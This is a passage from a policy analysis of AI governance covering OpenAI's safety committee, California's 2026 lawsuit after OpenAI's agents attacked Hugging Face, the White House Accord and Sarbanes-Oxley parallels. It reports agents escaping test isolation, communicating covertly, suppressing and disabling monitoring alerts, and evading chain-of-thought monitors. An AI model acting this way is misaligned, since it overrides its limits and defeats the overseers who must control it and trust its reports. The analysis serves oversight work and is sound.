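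The code is clearer than the Act about internal use. It defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else, so the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks extends to use by a company's own staff. Signatories must also isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out of the company, and the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. A lawyer for a developer could still argue that the code can't extend the Act. If the Act doesn't cover a purely internal model, the Commission may have no power to fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise about it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

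Even on the wider reading, the AI Office would learn about internal use late. A company must complete its full assessment before release, and the Model Report is due at about the same time. A company that used a model only internally for six weeks, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, would have to run only the lighter tests unless their results or an incident required more. Kwon and Casper add that the company itself decides whether a later change is "material" enough to require a new assessment. This is a particular problem for internal models, which staff can change every day without issuing a new version.

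A company that never released a model might never have to send a Model Report about it. Officials would have the company's general framework and whatever they could gather from reports on its other models. In those reports, the company must explain how it has used each model to develop or test AI, and describe the tools, including other AI models, that it plans to use for improvements over the next six months. An attentive official might notice a powerful unreleased model in that description and request more information, if the company had described it plainly enough to recognise.

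## OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general and the lawsuit that followed

In October 2025 OpenAI accepted 20 governance conditions that bind no other AI developer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have delayed a restructuring the company wanted, and they used that power to settle who at OpenAI makes the final decisions on safety and what those people may consider. The conditions build on OpenAI's own mission and a committee it already had, whereas the European code gives every signatory the same responsibilities. OpenAI's conditions are therefore a good example of an outside authority fitting a procedure to one institution's purpose. Thirteen months later, California sued the company over how it tests its models.

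### Charity law and its limits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation based in San Francisco. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money but kept control of it. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end that control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

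The people a charity exists to help are usually too numerous and scattered to take it to court, so a state official acts for them. In a memorandum with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) relies on a statute that makes his office primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites court decisions to the same effect. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

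Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. After both pressed the company, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. They had leverage because they could complicate the restructuring or possibly stop it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

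Attorneys general would not have this power over an ordinary company. Not For Private Gain explains that they are the main regulators of nonprofits, not of public benefit corporations. If the nonprofit had given up control, charity law would have let officials check how it spent its money but not how the business tested its models. No charity controls Google or Meta, so a state that wanted the same conditions from them would need a new statute or some other legal claim. Even at OpenAI, charity law applies only to what the nonprofit has the power to do, which is presumably why many of the conditions protect its powers.

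### Only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests. But on safety and security, OpenAI's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model, its testers want another month to examine a worrying result, and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary company could treat the lost sales as a reason to release the model now, but OpenAI's directors must not consider them.

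However, the mission is broad enough that directors could still justify considering revenue. A director could argue that OpenAI can make AI benefit humanity only if it stays ahead of less careful rivals, that staying ahead takes revenue, and that a month's delay would therefore harm the mission. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause. A director who sincerely believes this may be complying with the rule, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether she is sincere. The rule is probably most useful to a dissenting director, who can quote it when a colleague brings up sales.

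The rule also applies only to safety and security, and OpenAI has not published its view of what those cover. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

### A committee with the last word

The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep its existing Safety and Security Committee on the nonprofit board, so that it would not become a committee of the company it oversees. Under the memorandum, the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can also demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power matters because the thresholds depend on tests, and people may have good reason to worry about something that no test measures.

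The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. He may attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee is a required function, and the memorandum specifies more of its design than usual, including where it sits, who can chair it and what it can stop. But the memorandum requires hardly any steps, and doesn't specify which concerns staff must bring to the committee, how quickly or with what evidence.

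The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training runs or tests. The committee may be able to halt those too, because it reviews safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them. The details are in the contract and a September 2024 board resolution, and OpenAI has published neither.

The agreement also gives California several ways to follow what OpenAI is doing:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
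- Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general may hire experts to examine these changes, at the nonprofit's expense.

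None of these duties requires OpenAI to tell the state about a safety incident when it happens. An official who relies on quarterly meetings might hear about an attack on another company three months late. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no fines.

In September 2025, while still reviewing the restructuring, Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that OpenAI should decide how to make ChatGPT safer. "We leave it to them for the how," he said. The memorandum is consistent with this view, because it protects a committee that OpenAI had designed for itself. Fuller preferred rules of this kind, and they are also practical. Boeing's employees struggled to see how a new safety system fitted with their old ones, whereas OpenAI's managers were already used to the committee. But this approach also leaves the weaknesses of an institution's own arrangement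 in place.

### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, challenged its turn towards profit. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

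Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a written policy because he was under oath and described actual decisions. But he was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, when or why. Since the committee had its powers by September 2024, one or both delays may have come before the agreement. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has seldom asked for anything they strongly opposed.

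The nonprofit is also less independent of the company than the agreement might suggest. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The other directors who could enforce the nonprofit's rights against the company also help run the company. Two directors joined both boards in July, and each leads a customer important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. The yearly training that the agreement requires for directors on both boards may remind them of their separate duties, but it can't remove the conflict between those duties.

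Investors also have some influence, because shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, even in the committee's decisions about releasing models.

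The committee also appears to lack staff. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The agreement requires the company to lend the nonprofit whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The board could therefore have insisted on technical staff for the committee. If it didn't, the overlap in membership may be part of the reason.

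Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have had the committee in mind, but the description is still odd because the nonprofit has the last word on safety.

OpenAI had until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Its first annual report was due around the same time. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had neither appointed the director nor issued the report, but the deadlines hadn't yet passed, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI missed them. A second separate director would help mainly by giving Kolter an ally, because most of the nonprofit's directors would still owe loyalty to both the nonprofit and the company.

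Not For Private Gain campaigns on this issue, and Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote its September report, is now a lawyer for nonprofits suing OpenAI. The report's judgements about compliance therefore deserve some caution, though most of its facts come from testimony, the agreement and OpenAI's publications. Other campaigners want Bonta to reopen the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. According to the Economic Security Project, they have asked him to examine whether the nonprofit's governance protects against conflicts of interest.

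### Decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an independent investigation. Not For Private Gain draws on both, as well as press reports and a conference talk by OpenAI researchers. The table lists the main decisions described in Not For Private Gain.

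| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From May | A team noticed agents on separate tasks, supposedly isolated from each other, exchanging messages | They did not understand its significance, and the agents' message board stayed in use |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a particular evaluation | They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
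| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board |
| 7 July | The server was working again | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack and reported it to law enforcement | OpenAI realised, about a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible |

The failure in May was a failure to escalate. Staff saw the warning sign but didn't know what it meant, and the discovery doesn't seem to have reached anyone who did. A fixed rule can help because staff can follow it without understanding what they have found. If they must report any contact between supposedly isolated agents to someone outside the project, they only need to recognise that the contact has happened.

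On 27 June, responders considered the activity and judged that the evaluation could continue. The public account doesn't identify who received their advice or who made the final decision. The phrase "not required" suggests that they may have been asking whether a standard compelled them to stop rather than whether stopping was wise. Either OpenAI had a written standard that was too narrow for this case, or it had none and the responders had to make one up while the evaluation was running.

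The restart on 7 July is harder to defend because by then the server had crashed, adding to the staff's earlier suspicions. They seem to have treated the crash mainly as something to repair. A rule requiring a written finding from someone outside the team before any restart might have led someone to ask why the agents had crashed the server. A rule to preserve evidence might have saved the message board, where the agents had recorded their plans and methods. Three days after the board disappeared, the agents found another way to communicate.

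OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the company had more than one chance to notice the gap.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation. That is a sensible job for it, but it comes too late to affect the decisions in the table. A committee that mostly reviews finished models, using evidence that staff have prepared for its reviews, may never hear about a strange test result.

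Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the incident. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since no public record shows that any director made a decision in these weeks, let alone chose profit over safety. The rule binds directors, but the people who decided whether to stop the evaluation were probably several levels below them. If the directors heard nothing, they could have obeyed the rule completely without affecting the outcome. This is a serious weakness in the agreement, which regulates the board carefully but has little to ensure that information reaches it.

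### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Eight other states had sued in October, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users.

No court has ruled on California's claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but doesn't claim direct knowledge. OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face and has called the attack a "warning shot". The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public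 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from a serious break-in to a brief unauthorised connection.

Bonta's other allegations will need evidence. He claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble for weeks, and that its culture puts growth ahead of safety. Better monitoring would help if staff missed the signs, but if they saw the signs and carried on, OpenAI would need someone with the authority to overrule them. The advice of 27 June could also have been an honest misjudgement.

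One of the state's two legal claims uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework, its older and stronger safety document.

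If that argument succeeds, the state could enforce OpenAI's stronger promises through consumer law, and designating a more modest document under SB 53 will have protected the company less than it might have hoped. Other companies might then decide to promise less everywhere.

The public nuisance claim avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any promise. A public nuisance is conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing could harm businesses, public bodies and anyone who uses the internet, and that this possible harm outweighs the testing's social value. The court would therefore have to weigh the tests' benefits against their risks, much as an ethics board does for a proposed study.

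Both laws apply to ordinary companies, so California could use them against developers that its charity powers don't reach. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, probably because the memorandum doesn't deal directly with the security of tests and sets no penalties.

The state asks for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. Counting by the number of people misled, for example, could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state aims to force a change in the company's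 business practices, and it is seeking a court order to do so.

California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire. He alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public information and blog posts, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that he also alleges the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, the quarterly meetings that the agreement guarantees him had not given him the information he needed.

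### "Every major AI lab"

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, complained that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem known to "every major AI lab". He added in a statement to the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it wanted to advance safety standards "for the entire industry".

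The reply is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems. But it doesn't answer the allegations, because OpenAI could have been careless even if its rivals were too. California also had reasons to start with OpenAI. The company's incident was arguably the most serious so far, and the state accuses it of withholding information. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may not remain the only defendant.

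OpenAI's complaint is a much stronger argument for common rules than for leaving OpenAI alone. If every developer has the same problem, an order against one leaves the others free to test as before, and OpenAI bears costs that its competitors avoid. Legislators could remove this unfairness by requiring all developers to contain and monitor their tests, as California's proposed baseline standards might.

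Another lawsuit covers the wider industry. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a court in San Francisco for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. An order against all five could make their procedures more uniform than any American statute has. But the plaintiffs allege that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems. If they prove that, a new committee or timetable would probably achieve little, and the logical remedy would be to stop development altogether. A judge may be reluctant to order five large companies to stop without a decision by legislators.

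### Procedures by court order

A judge who ruled against OpenAI could write a general order or a detailed one. Reuters reports that Bonta said he wanted the court to make OpenAI obey the law and ensure that it develops and tests its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives a more specific account of the request, saying it was for monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order that only required safe testing would leave both sides arguing about what it meant, probably after another accident. A detailed order would require the judge to decide what makes a testing environment secure, a question that OpenAI's own engineers got wrong.

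Chafee's doubts about judges who rule on things they don't understand apply here, and so does the California Supreme Court's reluctance to design hearings for universities. But the court was partly protecting education from procedures that might interfere with it. Insecure tests are not part of OpenAI's purpose the way education is part of a university's, and Hugging Face had no say in them.

Courts are much better at finding out what happened. Most of what the public knows about the Safety and Security Committee's work comes from testimony in a case that Musk brought for other reasons. Bonta's lawyers could use this case to ask witnesses under oath who gave the advice of 27 June, who received it and whether Kolter ever heard about it. The answers would help legislators even if the judge never designed a procedure, unless a settlement kept them private.

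They would also let a judge base an order on proven failures. It might include these requirements:

- Monitoring must run during every evaluation of a model with advanced cyber abilities, and the evaluation must stop if the monitoring fails.
- Staff who find supposedly isolated agents communicating must stop the evaluation first and investigate afterwards.
- Someone outside the team must approve any restart in writing.
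- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee must hear about any escape within a day.

Each of these addresses a gap from the summer of 2026, and an inspector could check them without knowing how to build a model. The last would also give engineers a route to the committee, which the 2025 agreement lacks. OpenAI has already promised more isolated testing environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, so some of these might do little more than hold it to those promises.

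The order could end up fitting only the last incident. Bonta notes in the lawsuit that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rule requiring monitoring to be switched on would not help if the agents could fake it. Strict stop rules could also produce many false alarms, which might lead staff to define "communicating" as narrowly as they could. Engineers may change a testing environment every week, but a judge can amend an order only after the parties have argued about it.

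The lawsuit may also make OpenAI and other developers less willing to disclose incidents, although it relies on such disclosures. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and California then drew on the company's disclosures in its complaint. Bonta can reply that voluntary disclosure was incomplete. NPR reports that, according to his office, OpenAI admitted to more cases than it had made public. Even so, a court order would work better if it required prompt reports and treated honestly reported incidents more leniently than concealed ones.

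OpenAI could also settle and draft the new procedures itself. The state would have to approve them, and the judge could enforce them. This would use OpenAI's knowledge of its own systems and suit an attorney general who prefers to let companies decide how to meet requirements. But OpenAI would press for the procedures that burden it least, so Bonta's office would need technical advisers who could tell when an easier measure was also a weaker one.

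Somebody has to check compliance, and a court has no inspectors. The FAA has inspectors, but it still neglected the safety system that Boeing had promised in its settlement. A judge could appoint an outside monitor with access to OpenAI's logs and staff, comparable to the access METR has had at Anthropic. Unlike METR, a monitor answering to the court could stay even if the company wanted it to leave. It would need to stay for a long time. At the industry's recent pace of releases, a five-year order would have to cover about 16 major models.

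## The White House Accord and its resemblance to financial control rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI, applies the same four requests to six companies, whereas a court order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. The accord is not legally binding. President Donald Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

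*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He also wrote the draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. It is a little surprising that Meta's chief executive proposed common procedures that include something close to an internal audit, because Meta had refused to sign the European code and scored zero for internal audit in SaferAI's study.

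### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
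2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model in training contacts an outside server and the monitoring software, which belongs to the first layer, raises an alert two hours late. The internal team should find out why and have the software repaired. The auditor should later test whether the repair worked and whether the team would notice another failure. The committee should hear about all of this and press managers if the repair is slow.

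The accord applies during training as well as after release, which is more than OpenAI clearly promises in its Frontier Governance Framework. But it doesn't give anyone in the four layers the authority to halt a training run. It also doesn't specify how quickly the team must act, what the auditor may see or how often the committee meets. If it were law, it would require developers to have certain functions but prescribe hardly any of the steps for carrying them out.

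The functions are close to the four responsibilities in the European code. A company that had adopted the code's full optional arrangement would have to change little, though it might need to hire an outside auditor.

### Dates for an undated promise

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies, and the White House issued a statement with some dates. CNA (2026) reports the main commitments:

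- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form the internal team and hire the external auditor.
- By the same day, they will announce how they will put the technical controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls".
- Also by 31 January, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

The wording about the board is weaker than the rest, because a company whose committee never met in January could say that it had tried. The December promise about technical controls is also modest. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement, in which the companies promise only "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls by that date, not the controls themselves.

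The dates are in an odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and while the technical controls are still only planned. This could work well if the auditor helps identify what the standards should cover. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge whether they were good enough.

It isn't clear whether the companies will write the standards jointly or separately. In the accord, they agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which suggests a joint text. The phrase "minimum internal standards" in the December statement suggests that each company may write its own. If so, the January deadline requires less than a disclosure duty does, because neither the accord nor the reported statement obliges a company to publish what it writes. A joint text would make procedures more alike,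 but all six companies would have to accept it, including the one that wanted the lightest burden.

The government could still influence the result. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a working group on the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Neither the accord nor the December statement gives the working group a right to approve the standards.

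### After a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a legal commentary on Mondaq notes that it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The lack of enforcement was deliberate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

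Officials have still threatened companies in general terms. In October the leaders of the task force warned that they would not tolerate companies that reported incidents late, did too little to correct them or failed to accept responsibility. The warning followed a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that, by Clayton's account, Anthropic was immediately told to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. A company that ignored this sensible instruction would not have broken the accord in any way a court could punish.

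Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton thinks consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover harm from AI. A public promise can matter under such laws. California's lawsuit already relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances, and a state could make a similar argument about a company that signed the accord and never hired an auditor. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder.

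### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a similar structure for the accounts of companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. Congress passed it in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Managers at both companies had misled investors about profits or debts, and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

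| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result | Company must monitor its models, and an internal team checks the monitoring |
| Personal responsibility | Chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts, and risk prison if they knowingly certify false ones | None |
| Outside auditor | Gives a public opinion on the controls at larger companies | Assesses the controls, with no duty to publish |
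| Board | Independent audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Independent committee receives the auditor's reports |
| Complaints | Committee must let employees report accounting concerns anonymously | None |
| Oversight of auditors | A public board sets standards and inspects audit firms | None |

The accord does not mention Sarbanes-Oxley, and its drafters don't appear to have drawn the parallel in public. Trump compared the document to a constitution. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, came closer. He compared the government's approach to AI with its promotion of both aviation and air safety, and with the SEC's double task of helping companies raise money and protecting investors. Commentators have made a more direct comparison. Mondaq likens the accord's four layers to arrangements at public companies, banks,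 manufacturers and health care businesses, though it doesn't single out Sarbanes-Oxley.

The drafters may have borrowed the structure from a routine they already knew. Zuckerberg and Huang run listed companies and have to certify their accounts and financial controls.

The missing complaints channel is a weakness. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and reported in a 2010 article that employees had exposed 17% of the cases and auditors 10%. Most of the frauds began before the act gave employees an anonymous route to the audit committee, and some employees lost their jobs for speaking up. An engineer who reads training logs probably knows as much about a model as an accounts clerk knows about invoices, and the outside auditor will see only a sample of what either sees.

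The act also bars an audit firm from designing the financial systems it audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that under the accord a firm could help build a developer's safety controls and then issue a favourable report on them. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from strict rules on who may do them, but Congress adopted a similar rule for financial audits after seeing what happened without one.

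### What the financial rules cost

Officials badly underestimated the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2003 the SEC expected companies to spend an average of $91,000 a year on management's assessment of its controls, excluding the auditor's work. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, then surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. These companies reported spending an average of $4.36 million on the first year's compliance, including the auditor's work. That was 48 times the SEC's much narrower estimate, but under 0.1% of their revenue.

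Small companies have less revenue to spread such costs over. GAO reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Most of the small companies did not yet have to comply with the rules on controls, so the gap mainly shows that any audit has a large fixed cost.

The public board that oversees auditors wrote its first standard in a way that auditors understood to require extensive testing of minor controls, which caused some of the early expense. In 2007 the board replaced it with a shorter standard and told auditors to start with the greatest risks. According to an SEC survey published in 2009, the average yearly cost at companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls fell from $2.87 million before the change to $2.33 million after it. Companies were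 also learning to do the work more cheaply, so the new standard doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, the board started with a detailed standard and had to withdraw it, which supports the advice of Schuett and colleagues to begin with principles.

Congress and the SEC gradually exempted small firms from the most expensive part, the auditor's opinion on controls. The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to many companies with revenue below $100 million. Managers at exempt companies generally still have to assess the controls themselves.

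The case for exemptions is weaker for the accord because all its signatories can afford an auditor. A law for the whole industry would need some threshold, like the $500 million in revenue in California's Senate Bill 53. But a small developer's model could do as much damage outside the company as a large one's, whereas a small company's accounting fraud mostly hurts its own investors and creditors.

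### Did companies misreport less?

The exemptions let researchers compare companies that needed an auditor's opinion with similar ones that didn't. GAO found in 2013 that a larger share of exempt companies had to correct published accounts. But exempt companies are also smaller and often have fewer accountants, so the lack of an auditor's opinion doesn't explain the whole difference.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay tried to weigh the costs against the benefits in a 2017 study of exempt companies between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the companies saved $388 million in audit fees. But by their estimate, companies that failed to disclose weak controls lost about $719 million in future earnings because they didn't fix the weaknesses, and investors temporarily overvalued them by about $935 million. These figures depend on the researchers' estimate of which companies had undisclosed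 weaknesses, which nobody can observe directly.

Peter Iliev reached a less favourable conclusion in 2010 by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line. The rules on controls made companies above the line report earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended. But their audit fees roughly doubled, and Iliev found that compliance had reduced the market value of small companies overall. His study covers the rules' first years, when they were most expensive.

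Companies may also have changed how they misled investors. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers relied less on accounting adjustments to improve their results and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. Such cuts are legal and auditors rarely object to them, although they can do a company more lasting harm than an optimistic estimate. Similarly, if auditors closely tested an AI developer's monitoring of training runs but paid little attention to evaluations, staff in a hurry might do more of their risky work in evaluations.

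The best-known critic of the act is Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, who called it "quack corporate governance" in a 2005 article. She reviewed the studies available when Congress passed the act and concluded that they did not support several of the act's main governance rules. Most found no sign that a fully independent audit committee improved a company's performance, or that an auditor's consulting work made its audits worse. In her account, Congress hurriedly adopted ideas during a scandal that reformers had wanted for years. She proposed making the rules optional, so companies could drop those that didn't suit them.

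Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that the research was more favourable to the act than Romano had said. In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers from the act's first decade. They found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved and that costs had fallen over time. But they warned that researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement the act had caused, because it had covered nearly all listed companies at once and stock exchanges and prosecutors were changing their practices during the same period.

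This answers Romano's prediction better than her complaint about method. Congress acted on weak evidence, and the later evidence is strongest for the auditor's opinion on controls, which was not her main target. This research supports the accord's external auditor more than its board committee. Romano's concern about haste also applies to the accord, which the six companies signed within about a week of Zuckerberg having the idea. But the accord is already optional, as she wanted governance rules to be.

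### Controls without an agreed standard

An auditor who checks a financial control knows what a correct result looks like. Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000. The auditor picks a sample of those payments, looks for the second signature and compares the amounts with the bank's records. If some signatures are missing, published standards help her decide whether the weakness is serious. The test is whether it could reasonably let a material error into the accounts. Other auditors would mostly reach the same answer, and the accounts themselves must follow thousands of pages of rules.

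Now suppose the control is a program that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alert if the model plans to escape its network. The auditor can confirm that the program was running and that someone read the alerts, but will find it much harder to learn how many escape plans the program missed. A bank has its own record of a payment, but there may be no independent record of what a model was trying to do. The model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, and it could learn to write nothing suspicious. OpenAI's agents have been able to suppress the alerts.

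Auditors also lack an agreed threshold for how much error is acceptable. An accountant can call an error of $1 million immaterial at a company with profits of $10 billion, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how often a monitoring program may miss an attempted break-in. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not specify a single testing method, so two auditors could examine similar companies and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

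Even with agreed standards, financial auditors often misjudge their clients' controls. In 2012 the public board that inspects auditors reported that in 46 of 309 audits from 2010, the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the client's controls. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had admitted to the weaknesses at the time, although in most cases an auditor had been checking. A favourable report on an AI developer's controls should therefore count for less than a favourable report on its accounts, at least for several years.

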